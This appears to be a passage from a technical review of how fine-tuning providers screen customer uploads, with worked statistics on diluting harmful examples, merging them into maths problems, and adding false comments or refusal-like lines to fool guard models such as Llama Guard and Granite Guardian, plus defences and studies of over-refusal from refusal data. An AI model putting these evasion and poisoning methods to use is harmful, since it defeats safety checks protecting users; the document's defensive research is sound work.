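Dilution makes the verdict on an upload less reliable, because the provider has to base that verdict on the number of flags, and benign examples produce flags too. Recall per example doesn't change, because the classifier still scores each example the same way.

### The expected share of flagged examples

Suppose an upload has $N$ examples, of which a share $p$ is harmful, and the classifier has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. On average it flags $Npr$ of the $Np$ harmful examples and $N(1-p)f$ of the $N(1-p)$ benign ones. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives the expected flagged share $q$:

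$$q = pr + (1-p)f = f + p(r-f)$$

A clean upload has $q = f$. Harmful examples raise the flagged share by $p(r-f)$, which shrinks in proportion to $p$ even though $r$ stays the same. Because $r$ is at most 1, the rise is at most $p$. If 1 percent of an upload is harmful, the flagged share rises by only one percentage point even with a perfect classifier.

### A worked upload

An upload with $N$ = 5,000 examples and $p$ = 1 percent contains 50 harmful examples and 4,950 benign ones. Suppose the classifier has a recall $r$ of 0.9 and a false positive rate $f$ of 2 percent. These rates are not far from what Mishra and colleagues measured for their retrained Llama Guard 3. The classifier then flags 45 harmful examples and 99 benign ones, so its precision is 45 of 144, or 31 percent. If the provider removes everything flagged, 5 harmful examples remain.

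A clean upload of the same size would raise about 100 flags. The exact number varies from file to file, and if the classifier's mistakes on different examples are independent, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{Nf(1-f)} = \sqrt{5{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 9.9$$

So 144 flags is 4.4 standard deviations above the number expected from a clean file, and fewer than one clean upload in ten thousand would reach it by chance. Although two thirds of the flags are wrong, the total is enough to distinguish the upload from a clean one, provided that $f$ really is 2 percent.

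With a recall of 0.5, which is in the range of Karne's results on outside benchmarks, the classifier raises 25 true flags and the same 99 false ones. Precision falls to 20 percent, and 25 harmful examples remain after the flagged ones are removed. The total of 124 flags is 2.4 standard deviations above the 100 expected from a clean upload, and about one clean upload in a hundred would raise at least that many.

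The same arithmetic shows what happens when someone adds benign examples to a fixed number of harmful ones. Writing $H$ for that number, the expected excess of flags, measured in standard deviations of a clean upload, is

$$z = \frac{H(r-f)}{\sqrt{Nf(1-f)}}$$

The numerator doesn't depend on the size of the upload, while the denominator grows with its square root. With 50 harmful examples, $r$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 2 percent:

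| Size of upload | Harmful share | True flags | False flags | Precision | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 45 | 9 | 83% | 14 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 45 | 99 | 31% | 4.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 45 | 999 | 4% | 1.4 |

The classifier flags 45 of the 50 malicious examples in every upload, but in the largest upload the excess of flagged examples is no bigger than the ordinary variation between clean files.

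### Why the provider doesn't know the false-positive rate

The calculations so far took $f$ as given. A provider can measure $f$ on a pool of benign text, but the result applies only to that pool, as Karne found when moving from one chat collection to another. The rate can vary even more between customers' files. In one audit, a moderation tool flagged about a tenth of a benign dataset, and a company like Ayala's, which trains a classifier for violent text, can expect an even higher rate.

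A small difference in $f$ between fields can reverse the verdict. A benign upload of 5,000 examples from a field where $f$ is 3 percent raises about 150 flags, more than the diluted upload's 144. If the diluted upload came from a field where $f$ is 1 percent, it would raise about 95 flags, fewer than the 100 that a benign upload of the same size raises on average when $f$ is 2 percent.

Solving the formula for the harmful share shows how sensitive it is:

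$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

With 144 flags, $q$ is 2.88 percent. If $f$ is 2 percent, $p$ is 1 percent, and if $f$ is 1 percent, $p$ is 2.1 percent. If $f$ is 2.88 percent, the file contains nothing harmful. A one-point error in $f$ changes the estimate of $p$ by slightly more than one point, which is as large as the quantity the provider is trying to estimate.

Larger uploads don't solve this, because they reduce the random variation in the flagged share but not the differences between customers. Suppose $f$ averages 2 percent across clean uploads, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between customers. The number of flags in a clean upload of 5,000 then has a standard deviation of about 51 instead of 10, so the 44 extra flags no longer stand out.

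The provider can narrow the uncertainty by comparing an upload with benign files from the same industry, or with the customer's earlier files if it trusts them. It can also have someone read a sample of the flagged examples. About 6 of 20 examples drawn at random from the 144 would be harmful, and the chance of drawing none is below one in a thousand. A reader who finds 20 harmless examples therefore has good reason to attribute the flags to a high $f$. However, reading samples takes staff time and requires customers to accept that people may read their data.

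### Three rules for acting on the flags

The strictest rule is to reject an upload if the classifier flags any example in it. A clean upload of $N$ examples then passes with probability $(1-f)^N$, again assuming independent mistakes. With a false-positive rate of $f$ = 2 percent, the provider would reject 18 percent of clean uploads with ten examples (the minimum that OpenAI and Microsoft accept), 64 percent of those with fifty, and nearly all of those with 5,000. To accept 99 percent of clean uploads with 5,000 examples, the provider would need a false-positive rate of about two in a million. Measuring such a rate would take millions of benign examples, and a threshold that strict would lower recall by an unknown amount.

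A more lenient rule rejects an upload when the flagged share exceeds some limit. OpenAI's notice about "too many examples" suggests a rule of this kind. With a limit of 2.5 percent, or 125 flags in 5,000, the provider rejects about 6 in 1,000 clean uploads if $f$ is 2 percent. The diluted upload passes about 3 percent of the time when recall is 0.9, but more than half the time when it is 0.5. The provider also rejects 98 percent of clean uploads from the field where $f$ is 3 percent.

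Even 6 wrongful rejections per 1,000 honest uploads can be too many if attacks are rare. If one upload in 1,000 is an attack diluted in this way and recall is 0.5, the provider rejects about six honest customers for every 1,000 uploads and has less than an even chance of stopping the one attacker.

Tests on OpenAI's service are consistent with this, though they don't reveal its rule for rejecting a file. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), a study of what happens when training data includes harmful examples, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues submitted uploads of 5,000 examples to fine-tune several GPT models. In eight of the uploads for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, between 0.5 and 2 percent of the examples contained harmful answers. OpenAI's check of the training file stopped none of the eight, but its test of the finished model blocked them all. Bowen and colleagues think the harmful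 examples were too few to reach the limit for rejecting a file, and speculate that OpenAI doesn't set a stricter limit because it would produce many false positives. The test of the finished model may produce false positives too, since it also blocked GPT-4o mini after training only on passages from books.

The remaining rule is to remove the flagged examples and train on the rest. Researchers often assume it when they compare defences. Ham and colleagues, for instance, gave the competing methods in their experiments a filter made from Llama Guard 3. Under this rule no honest customer loses a whole project to a false alarm, and the provider need not know $f$ to decide whether to accept the job. The harmful share after removal is

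$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-q}$$

which is 0.10 percent in the worked upload at a recall of 0.9 and 0.51 percent at a recall of 0.5. *GradShield* (2026), which filters examples by their gradients, tested harmful shares from 10 to 90 percent, so its results say little about uploads this dilute.

Removal fails in two ways. The 99 benign examples it discards are the ones in the customer's file that look most harmful, and they may include refusals that the customer added to make the model safer. The rule also guarantees that training goes ahead on whatever the classifier missed, and at worst an attacker learns that some of the data went unused.

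A provider can avoid thresholds by removing a fixed fraction of every upload. *DataShield* (2026) describes a test on samples of 10,000 examples from two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers removed the 20 percent that each method ranked as most likely to weaken safety, then trained on the rest. This made attacks on the trained models succeed less often, but some models were still much less safe. The datasets were benign to begin with, so the remaining damage didn't come from harmful answers that a text classifier had missed. Another drawback is that a customer with 5,000 good examples would lose 1,000 of them.

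### When examples resemble one another

The formula for the expected flagged share holds even if the classifier's mistakes are related, because averages add either way. The standard deviations and the probabilities of passing hold only if the mistakes are independent, meaning that missing one harmful example doesn't change the chance of missing the next.

The classifier's misses are unlikely to be independent in real uploads. One person or one model may write all the harmful examples, so they share a subject and a style. In the extreme case, the classifier catches all of them or none. With $r$ = 0.9 and 50 harmful examples, an average of 5 still remain after filtering, but the classifier removes all 50 from nine in ten such uploads and none from the rest. If the misses were independent, the chance of all 50 remaining would be $0.1^{50}$, which is effectively zero.

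Recall measured on a varied test set can therefore be badly wrong for a particular upload. On a test set with equal numbers of Karne's blunt and indirect requests, Qwen3Guard's recall would be about 0.7, so a provider would expect it to miss 15 of 50 harmful examples. If all 50 were indirect, recall would be 0.4 and it would miss 30.

The reject-on-any-flag rule depends on independence more than the others do. If detections are independent, the rule could in principle work with a very strict threshold and a recall of only 0.1, since the chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmful examples would be 99.5 percent. If the classifier catches either all 50 or none, that chance falls to 10 percent.

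Benign examples also resemble one another, because many businesses produce training files from templates. A phrase that sets off the classifier in one row will set it off in every row with the same template. Suppose a clean upload of 5,000 rows consists of 100 templates with 50 rows each, and the classifier flags 2 percent of templates. The expected number of flags is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to 70, so a count of 144 is unremarkable.

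Similarity among harmful examples can also help the provider. Once a reviewer has confirmed that one example is harmful, software can search the rest of the upload for similar text, including examples that scored just under the threshold. This search finds some of the harmful examples the classifier missed, but it can raise false alarms of its own.

### What the surviving examples can do

Whether 5 or 25 survivors matter depends on how a model responds to small amounts of harmful data. Besides the GPT models, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 openly available models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The work dates from 2024 and the peer-reviewed version from 2025, so all the models are now old.

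Each upload had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 percent were harmful. The benign examples were passages from books, split so that the model learned to continue them, and the harmful ones were helpful answers to dangerous questions. After five passes over the data, the researchers gave each model 50 harmful requests. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how specific, convincing and free of refusals they were. The result of interest is how much fine-tuning raised this score.

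Higher harmful shares generally led to more harmful behaviour, and larger models generally learned it faster. Bowen and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of model size, holding the harmful share and model series constant. After five passes, the score rose by 0.063 more for each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count (standard error 0.020). If the logarithm is natural, as the spacing of their chart suggests, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more.

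The same pattern appeared when the harmful data were politically slanted answers (0.040 per unit). For code with a hidden flaw, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (0.024, standard error 0.016). Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, or that their safety training may be easier to remove.

Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected by harmful answers than smaller ones. Even after a correction for singling out this series once the results were known, there was a 96 percent probability that the reversal was real. The smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversal may reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than a robust large one.

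The study provides little evidence about the most dilute uploads because it tested no harmful share between zero and 0.5 percent. It also used only low-rank adaptation. After one pass over the data, model size had a weaker effect at lower harmful shares. In later passes, that difference was no longer significant for harmful answers, but the analysis was exploratory and covered a narrow range.

The latest measurement, from October 2026, is in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning). Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B on uploads of 10,000 examples. The benign examples were a mix of instructions, mathematics, code and other tasks, which is closer to customers' data than passages from books. For some uploads, they also trained a second model on the same prompts in the same order, but with refusals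 in place of the harmful answers. They then attacked every model with four methods for getting past refusals.

At a harmful share of 1 percent, attacks on Llama succeeded 38 percentage points more often after training on the harmful answers than after training on the refusals. At 5 percent, the gap was 52 points. For Qwen, the gaps were 12 points at 1 percent and 21 points at 5 percent. Because the comparison models were trained on refusals, these gaps may overstate the damage relative to a model trained on benign data alone. There were only three pairs for each model and share, but attacks succeeded more often after the harmful training in every pair. Merged examples can also have large effects at low shares. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports attack success of 31.8 percent when merged examples made up 1 percent of the upload.

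A provider can't assume that halving the harmful share of an upload halves the harm, because a model's misbehaviour may not rise smoothly with that share. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the effect depends on the fraction of incorrect data in the mix. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), misbehaviour rose with the harmful share on average, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share or appeared suddenly above a certain level.

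The share of harmful examples may also not be the right thing to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger appeared. The number of harmful examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But Bao and colleagues found that the mark harmful training leaves in a model's weights followed the share of harmful examples more closely than their number.

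The studies' designs may explain the disagreement. Souly and colleagues made one pass over each file, so the number of harmful examples equaled the number of times the model trained on one. In the comparison by Bao and colleagues, training always lasted 100 steps. Smaller files were repeated more often, so the share of harmful examples determined how many times the model trained on harmful text. Both results would follow if the effect depends on that number. Benign examples in a diluted upload would then give little protection to a provider that makes a fixed number of passes, even though they make the upload harder to detect.

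In the worked upload, a recall of 0.5 leaves 25 harmful examples among 4,876, almost exactly the smallest non-zero dose that Bowen and colleagues tested. A recall of 0.9 leaves 5, well below that dose. The remaining harmful examples are also not typical, because the classifier has already removed the ones it recognises. They may be milder and teach the model less, or they may be just as harmful but worded in ways the classifier handles badly. Experiments that mix in randomly selected harmful examples cannot show which is the case.

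## Controlled tests: recall when harmful and benign text share one example

In a merged example, a harmful answer and the harmless text around it get a single score, whereas in a diluted upload they are scored separately. The harmless text can therefore pull a merged example's score below the threshold. Researchers measured the resulting loss of recall in two controlled tests, keeping the harmful text the same and changing only the text around it.

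### How harmless text lowers the score

In a classifier that adds up word weights, words that are common in benign training text have negative weights, so most harmless sentences lower the sum. Suppose a harmful answer contributes +4, each harmless paragraph around it contributes −3, and the constant $b$ is zero. The answer alone scores $\sigma(4)$, or 0.98. With one harmless paragraph the score is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and with two it is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, although every harmful word is still there. A probe that averages over the text has the same weakness, as the earlier example of ten dangerous tokens in a thousand showed.

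A guard model processes the whole example and outputs one verdict rather than literally averaging, so a single bad sentence could in principle decide the verdict. Whether it does depends on the training data. Guards are trained mostly on single question-answer pairs, most of which are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so they see few examples that are nine-tenths schoolwork and still unsafe. If mathematics appears only under the safe label, the guard may even treat it as evidence of safety, which would be another of the shortcuts that Karne describes. The experiments below are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

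Long examples can also get past a classifier through truncation. Classifiers have a maximum input length (512 tokens for the original BERT), and software often cuts off any text beyond that limit. If the training job accepts longer examples than the classifier does, the model trains on unscreened text. A provider can prevent this by comparing the two limits and splitting long examples before scoring them.

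### Harmful answers among maths problems

In June 2026, *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, by An, Yang and colleagues, tested merging harmful and benign text. The team took harmful question-answer pairs from PureBad, which has 100 examples, and from the unsafe part of BeaverTails. They placed each pair among school math word problems from GSM8K, so that one training example contained several questions and an answer to each.

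An and colleagues then ran two guard models, IBM's Granite Guardian-3.0-8B and Google's ShieldGemma-9B, on the harmful pairs alone and on the same pairs with increasing amounts of mathematics around them. On both collections, both guards blocked substantially fewer of the merged examples than of the plain ones. The researchers call this a stress test of guard-based filtering and don't claim that merging defeats every detector. Their examples are also artificial, since few real customers' files would jump from a math problem about clip sales to a question about crime. A guard might do better or worse on harmful text that fits its surroundings.

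The merged examples still taught models to comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on files in which every example merged mathematics with PureBad, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 81.2 percent of test prompts, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 95.1 percent after training on plain PureBad. Gemma-3-4B-IT reached 91.5 percent either way. Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 87.8 to 42.2 percent, but that comparison is unreliable because it was trained on plain PureBad for many more passes over the data. Qwen's rate was still 51.5 percent when merged examples made up only 5 percent of an otherwise clean file.

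Merging harmful and benign text in one example can also hide the damage from tests of the finished model. In a backdoor version of the experiment, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 1.8 percent of harmful questions asked on their own and to 85.5 percent of those asked with a maths problem.

### Learning less from suspicious tokens

An and colleagues propose a defence called Dual-Reference SFT, which keeps merged examples in the training file but reduces the influence of their harmful-looking tokens. It finds these tokens by comparing two reference models. One is the safety-trained model that the customer wants to fine-tune. The other is a copy whose safety training the researchers broke by fine-tuning it on 2,500 unsafe examples. The two models give similar probabilities to the tokens of a benign response, but the broken copy gives much higher probabilities to the tokens of a harmful one.

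Let $a_t$ be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token $t$, and $b_t$ the probability that the broken copy gives to it. The full loss adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, to files that have only one response per prompt. With the very small regularisation constant in these experiments, the result is close to ordinary fine-tuning with each token's contribution multiplied by

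$$g_t = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2a_t}{a_t+b_t}\right)$$

When the two models agree, $g_t$ is 1 and the model learns from the token as usual. If $a_t$ is 0.01 and $b_t$ is 0.19, $g_t$ is 0.1 and the model learns a tenth as much.

The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on merged examples. Attack success is the percentage of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. The task score measures accuracy for mathematics and, for dialogue summaries, word overlap with a reference summary.

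| Model | Benign and harmful data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, Dual-Reference | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Dual-Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Maths, PureBad | 42.2 | 1.3 | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Maths, BeaverTails | 37.7 | 2.9 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries, PureBad | 77.2 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, PureBad | 81.2 | 33.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
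| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, BeaverTails | 54.5 | 26.5 | 74.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Summaries, PureBad | 83.3 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Maths, PureBad | 91.5 | 42.0 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Maths, BeaverTails | 59.7 | 19.0 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Summaries, PureBad | 90.0 | 75.4 | 50.5 | 47.9 |

The method lowered attack success in every row, and by more than either of two older defences did. Task scores fell by at most about four points. But only Llama 2, the oldest of the three models, came close to being safe, and only when the benign text was mathematics. When An and colleagues used the same method to train on plain PureBad, attack success was 1.8 percent for Qwen and 3.9 percent for Gemma, compared with 33.3 and 42.0 percent on the merged data. This suggests that merging weakens a token-level defence as well as a guard.

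The defence also depends on what the broken copy has learned. If an upload contains a kind of harm missing from the 2,500 unsafe examples, the two reference models may score it similarly, and the model then trains on the harmful tokens at full strength. Cutting the unsafe examples from 2,500 to 250 raised attack success on plain BeaverTails data from 14.3 to 19.8 percent. Preparing the scores is quick, taking 52 seconds for about 8,000 maths examples on four H200 graphics processors.

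### Misleading text added to a harmful answer

An attacker can also add text to a harmful answer to mislead the guard about it. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often five guards missed PureBad examples, both unchanged and with either of two short additions. One addition was a false comment about the response, meant to fool Granite Guardian, and the other was a line that resembled a refusal, meant to fool Llama Guard.

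| Guard model | Missed, as written (%) | Missed, with false comment (%) | Missed, with refusal-like line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 15 | 13 | 37 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18 | 19 | 22 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 3 | 34 | 16 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 3 | 14 | 12 |

With 100 examples, each percentage point is one example. The rise from 3 to 34 is far too large to be chance, but a change from 18 to 19 could easily be. The table reports misses but not false-positive rates, so we can't tell whether Granite Guardian caught more plain examples because it is more accurate or because it flags more of everything. Granite Guardian was a reasonable guard to choose. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that its models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an independent comparison of guards.

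The false comment hardly affected Llama Guard, which suggests a simple precaution for providers, flagging an example when either of two guards does. An example then gets through only if both guards miss it, so Granite Guardian 3.1 2B and Llama Guard 3 1B together could miss at most 13 percent of the examples with the false comment and at most 16 percent of those with the refusal-like line. However, the combined false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two guards' rates. An attacker who knew about both guards would also have a reason to look for text that fools both.

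To see how the missed harmful examples affect a model, Peng and colleagues removed the flagged examples and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the rest. They then used GPT-4o to measure the share of the model's responses to harmful prompts that were safe. The prompts came from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories.

| Training data | Harmful examples left | Safe responses, AdvBench (%) | Safe responses, HEx-PHI (%) |
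|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | none | 90.2 | 75.5 |
| PureBad, unfiltered | 100 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Filtered with Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 3 | 79.2 | 56.4 |
| Filtered with Llama Guard 3 8B | 18 | 56.4 | 40.6 |
| With refusal-like line, filtered with Llama Guard 3 8B | 22 | 26.9 | 19.1 |
| With false comment, filtered with Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 34 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

With only three missed examples, safety on AdvBench fell by 11 percentage points after ten passes over the data. The number of misses doesn't fully explain the loss of safety. Llama Guard missed only four more examples with the refusal-like line than without it, yet the share of safe responses fell by half.

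These files were entirely harmful, and Granite Guardian still flagged 66 of the 100 examples with the false comment. A provider that rejects uploads with too many flags would have stopped that job, but one that removes flagged examples and trains on the rest would have produced an unsafe model. In a more realistic test, Peng and colleagues used a maths file in which 5 percent of the examples were plain PureBad examples. After training, 55.2 percent of the model's AdvBench responses were safe when Granite Guardian had filtered the file, compared with 4.2 percent without a filter.

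### Scoring a response as it unfolds

Peng and colleagues found that the same guards give more useful information when they score a response in stages. They divide the response into segments of $M$ tokens, five in most experiments, and have the guard score the prompt with everything up to the end of segment $k$:

$$V_k = \sigma\big(u_k^{\text{safe}} - u_k^{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $u_k^{\text{safe}}$ and $u_k^{\text{unsafe}}$ are the raw values the guard assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its verdict at that point. A score near 1 means that the response looks safe so far. On plain PureBad examples, the average score stays near zero throughout. With the false comment added, it stays low through the harmful part and rises sharply only near the end. The score is therefore most misleading when the response is finished, which is when a guard that gives only one verdict judges it.

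Their training method uses these scores as weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k}\ \sum_{t \in \text{segment } k}\Big[V_k\,\ell_t + \lambda\,(1-V_k)\,D_t\Big]$$

The term $\ell_t$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on token $t$. $D_t$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions for that token and the original model's, which is zero when they agree, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. In a segment with $V_k$ = 0.95, the model learns almost normally. In one with $V_k$ = 0.05, the ordinary loss has a twentieth of its usual weight, and the penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Misleading text at the end of a response can't change the weight of earlier segments, because the guard scored them before it received that text.

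With the false comment added to every PureBad example, 84.6 percent of the trained model's AdvBench responses were safe, compared with 14.8 percent after filtering with the same guard. For the maths file with 5 percent harmful examples, 95.0 percent of AdvBench responses were safe, and accuracy on mathematics was 36.4 percent, compared with 33.0 percent after ordinary training. The choice of guard mattered less than it did for filtering. Across four guards, 85.6 to 90.2 percent of AdvBench responses were safe after training on plain PureBad.

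The method also worked when harmful answers began with safe-sounding text. After training, 91.9 percent of AdvBench responses were safe, compared with 1.0 percent under an older defence that mainly protects the first five tokens. *GradShield* uses a gradient-based filter that doesn't depend on a guard model's classification. In a similar test with innocuous openings, attack success was 7 percent with the filter, 100 percent without it and 4 percent before fine-tuning. However, these tests mixed harmful and benign text only mildly, since the rest of each response was still plainly harmful.

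Shorter segments give somewhat more protection but need more computation. In the test with misleading text, the share of safe responses on HEx-PHI fell from 73.6 percent with one-token segments to 65.2 percent with fifteen-token segments. Scoring 100 PureBad examples with the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian on eight A40 GPUs took 1.92 minutes with one-token segments and 0.43 minutes with five-token segments. With five-token segments, scoring 5,000 similar examples would take about 22 minutes, or a little over an hour with an 8-billion-parameter guard.

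Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the share of harmful responses after training:

$$H_{\text{new}} \le H_{\text{original}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the average divergence between the two models over a whole response, and $\delta$ is the guard's miss rate on the harmful segment it handles worst. The limit gives a provider little reassurance because the middle term alone reaches 1, or 100 percent, when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and $\delta$ could be close to 1 for any guard with a blind spot.

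The experimental results are stronger evidence than the proof, but they cover a narrow range. The researchers tested the method on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the models in the maths experiments were no larger. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learn harmful behaviour faster, so a commercial model may respond differently. The misleading text was also designed for filters that classify each response as a whole. An attacker who knew about the partial scores would look for harmful text that the guard rates as safe at every stage, and the method has no other way to detect such text because it takes all its information from the guard.

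### Taking the highest score among the segments

A provider can score each segment of an example separately and give the example the score of its worst segment, without changing how it trains. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) uses a version of this as a baseline. It takes the maximum score over the segments and the whole text, which requires one run of the guard per segment. Because the maximum includes the whole text's score, the final score can never be lower than the ordinary one, so recall can't fall at the same threshold.

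Suppose, with invented numbers, that an example has ten segments. Nine are harmless and have a harm score of 0.05, and the tenth is harmful and scores 0.90. A classifier that averages gives the example

$$\frac{9 \times 0.05 + 0.90}{10} = 0.135$$

and passes it at a threshold of 0.5. The maximum is 0.90, so the provider flags it.

A benign example is now wrongly flagged if any of its ten segments is, just as one false flag rejects a clean ten-example upload under the reject-on-any-flag rule. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of benign segments, independently of one another, it again flags 18.3 percent of benign examples. To bring that back to 2 percent, the provider has to raise the threshold until only about 0.2 percent of benign segments exceed it, which also lowers recall on harmful segments.

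The table applies this to an upload of 5,000 examples, 50 of which are merged. It assumes recall of 30 percent for one score per example, 90 percent for the maximum at the lower threshold, and 70 percent for the maximum at the higher threshold. As in the earlier calculation for diluted uploads, the last column compares the expected number of flags with the number expected for a clean upload.

| Rule | False-positive rate per example | True flags | False flags | Precision | Excess, in standard deviations |
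|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per example | 2% | 15 | 99 | 13% | 1.4 |
| Maximum, lower threshold | 18.3% | 45 | 905 | 5% | 1.3 |
| Maximum, higher threshold | 2% | 35 | 99 | 26% | 3.4 |

At the lower threshold, using the maximum triples the number of merged examples caught but makes the upload no easier to tell from a clean one. At the higher threshold, it catches more merged examples and also makes the upload easier to tell from a clean one. That gain depends on recall dropping only to 70 percent, which a provider would have to check on its own data.

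Segments of one example usually share a topic and a style, so false alarms tend to fall in the same examples. The true rate at the lower threshold would therefore lie between 2 and 18.3 percent. The rate also rises with length, and at the higher threshold a benign example with 50 segments would set off a false alarm nearly 10 percent of the time. Unless the provider adjusts the threshold for length, a customer who uploads long documents would lose far more benign examples than one who uploads short chats.

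Cutting text into pieces also removes context. A line about lethal doses may look dangerous alone but be routine in a nursing manual, and a list of steps may look harmless without the question it answers. Scoring all of the response up to a given point, as Peng and colleagues do, keeps the context but also keeps earlier harmless text that might lower the score. Keeping each question together with its answer avoids some of these errors.

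Providers could also retrain the guard on merged examples. Karne's results suggest that the training data would need both harmful text merged with benign text and benign text merged with other benign text. Without the second kind, the guard might learn to treat several questions in one example as a sign of danger and start to flag ordinary worksheets.

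## Controlled tests: refusals in the training data

Training examples with the same refusal wording can be useful, annoying or dangerous, depending on the request and the rest of the response. In a good refusal, the response declines a harmful request, such as how to break into a house. In a needless refusal, the response uses the same words to decline a harmless request, such as how to blow up a balloon. In a contradicted refusal, the response to a harmful request apologizes and then helps anyway. A provider would want to keep the good refusals and remove the contradicted ones.

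The table shows how three simple checks would label these examples. The prompt-only classifier scores the request alone. The keyword rule passes any example whose response contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". The pair classifier scores the request and response together and labels the example safe or unsafe.

| Example | Prompt-only classifier | Refusal-keyword rule | Pair classifier |
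|---|---|---|---|
| Good refusal | Flags it, because the request is harmful | Passes it, because of the phrase | Passes it, because the response gives no harmful help |
| Needless refusal | Passes it, because the request is harmless | Passes it, because of the phrase | Passes it, because nothing in it is dangerous |
| Contradicted refusal | Flags it, because the request is harmful | Passes it, because of the phrase | Flags it, if the harmful text outweighs the phrase |

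The prompt-only classifier can't distinguish a good refusal from a contradicted one, since both may answer the same request. Reversing the keyword rule so that it flags every refusal would catch the contradicted refusals but also discard the good ones. Only the pair classifier can classify both correctly, but neither of its two labels fits needless refusals.

In practice, a pair classifier may also miss harmful answers that contain a refusal, as Llama Guard did when Peng and colleagues added a refusal-like line to such answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) points to a likely cause in the guards' training data. Among the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training set, no refusal is labeled harmful. Another training set, GR-Train, has 114 such examples, or 0.58 percent of its refusals. A guard trained on data like these will probably learn that a refusal phrase signals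 a safe response, a shortcut like the one Karne found for writing styles.

### How many refusals are too many

An upload containing only good refusals can still damage a model. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made the first measurements in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, using models that had no safety training. They took 2,000 hostile questions from a public collection, rewrote them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures.

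Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples and was substantially lower with 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2 to 5 percent of the training file. Bianchi and colleagues put the useful amount at about 3 percent. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9 percent of the file, LLaMA 7B gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this overcaution. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, stayed within half a percentage point of 77 percent however many safety examples were added, so a provider that tests only general ability after training would miss it.

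These models are now old, but a newer experiment covers a wider range of safety-example counts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on general instructions plus 256 to 2,048 safety examples. They also split each refusal into its stock phrase and its explanation of why the request is dangerous, and trained separate models on the phrase, the explanation or both. The table gives the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

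| Safety examples | Phrase only | Phrase and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 39 | 71 |
| 512 | 32 | 37 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 36 | 71 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 35 | 70 |

Each of these models answered at most 3 percent of the harmful AdvBench prompts, so the extra refusals added almost no safety by that measure. If the number of general examples stayed at 1,024, as in the main experiments, safety data grew from 20 to 67 percent of the file. The other three models lost less from the same increase in bare refusals (Mistral, for example, fell from 56 to 41 percent). For them, the explanations alone also became somewhat harmful in large numbers. Cutting the explanations to one sentence made little difference, so their length does not explain why they did better.

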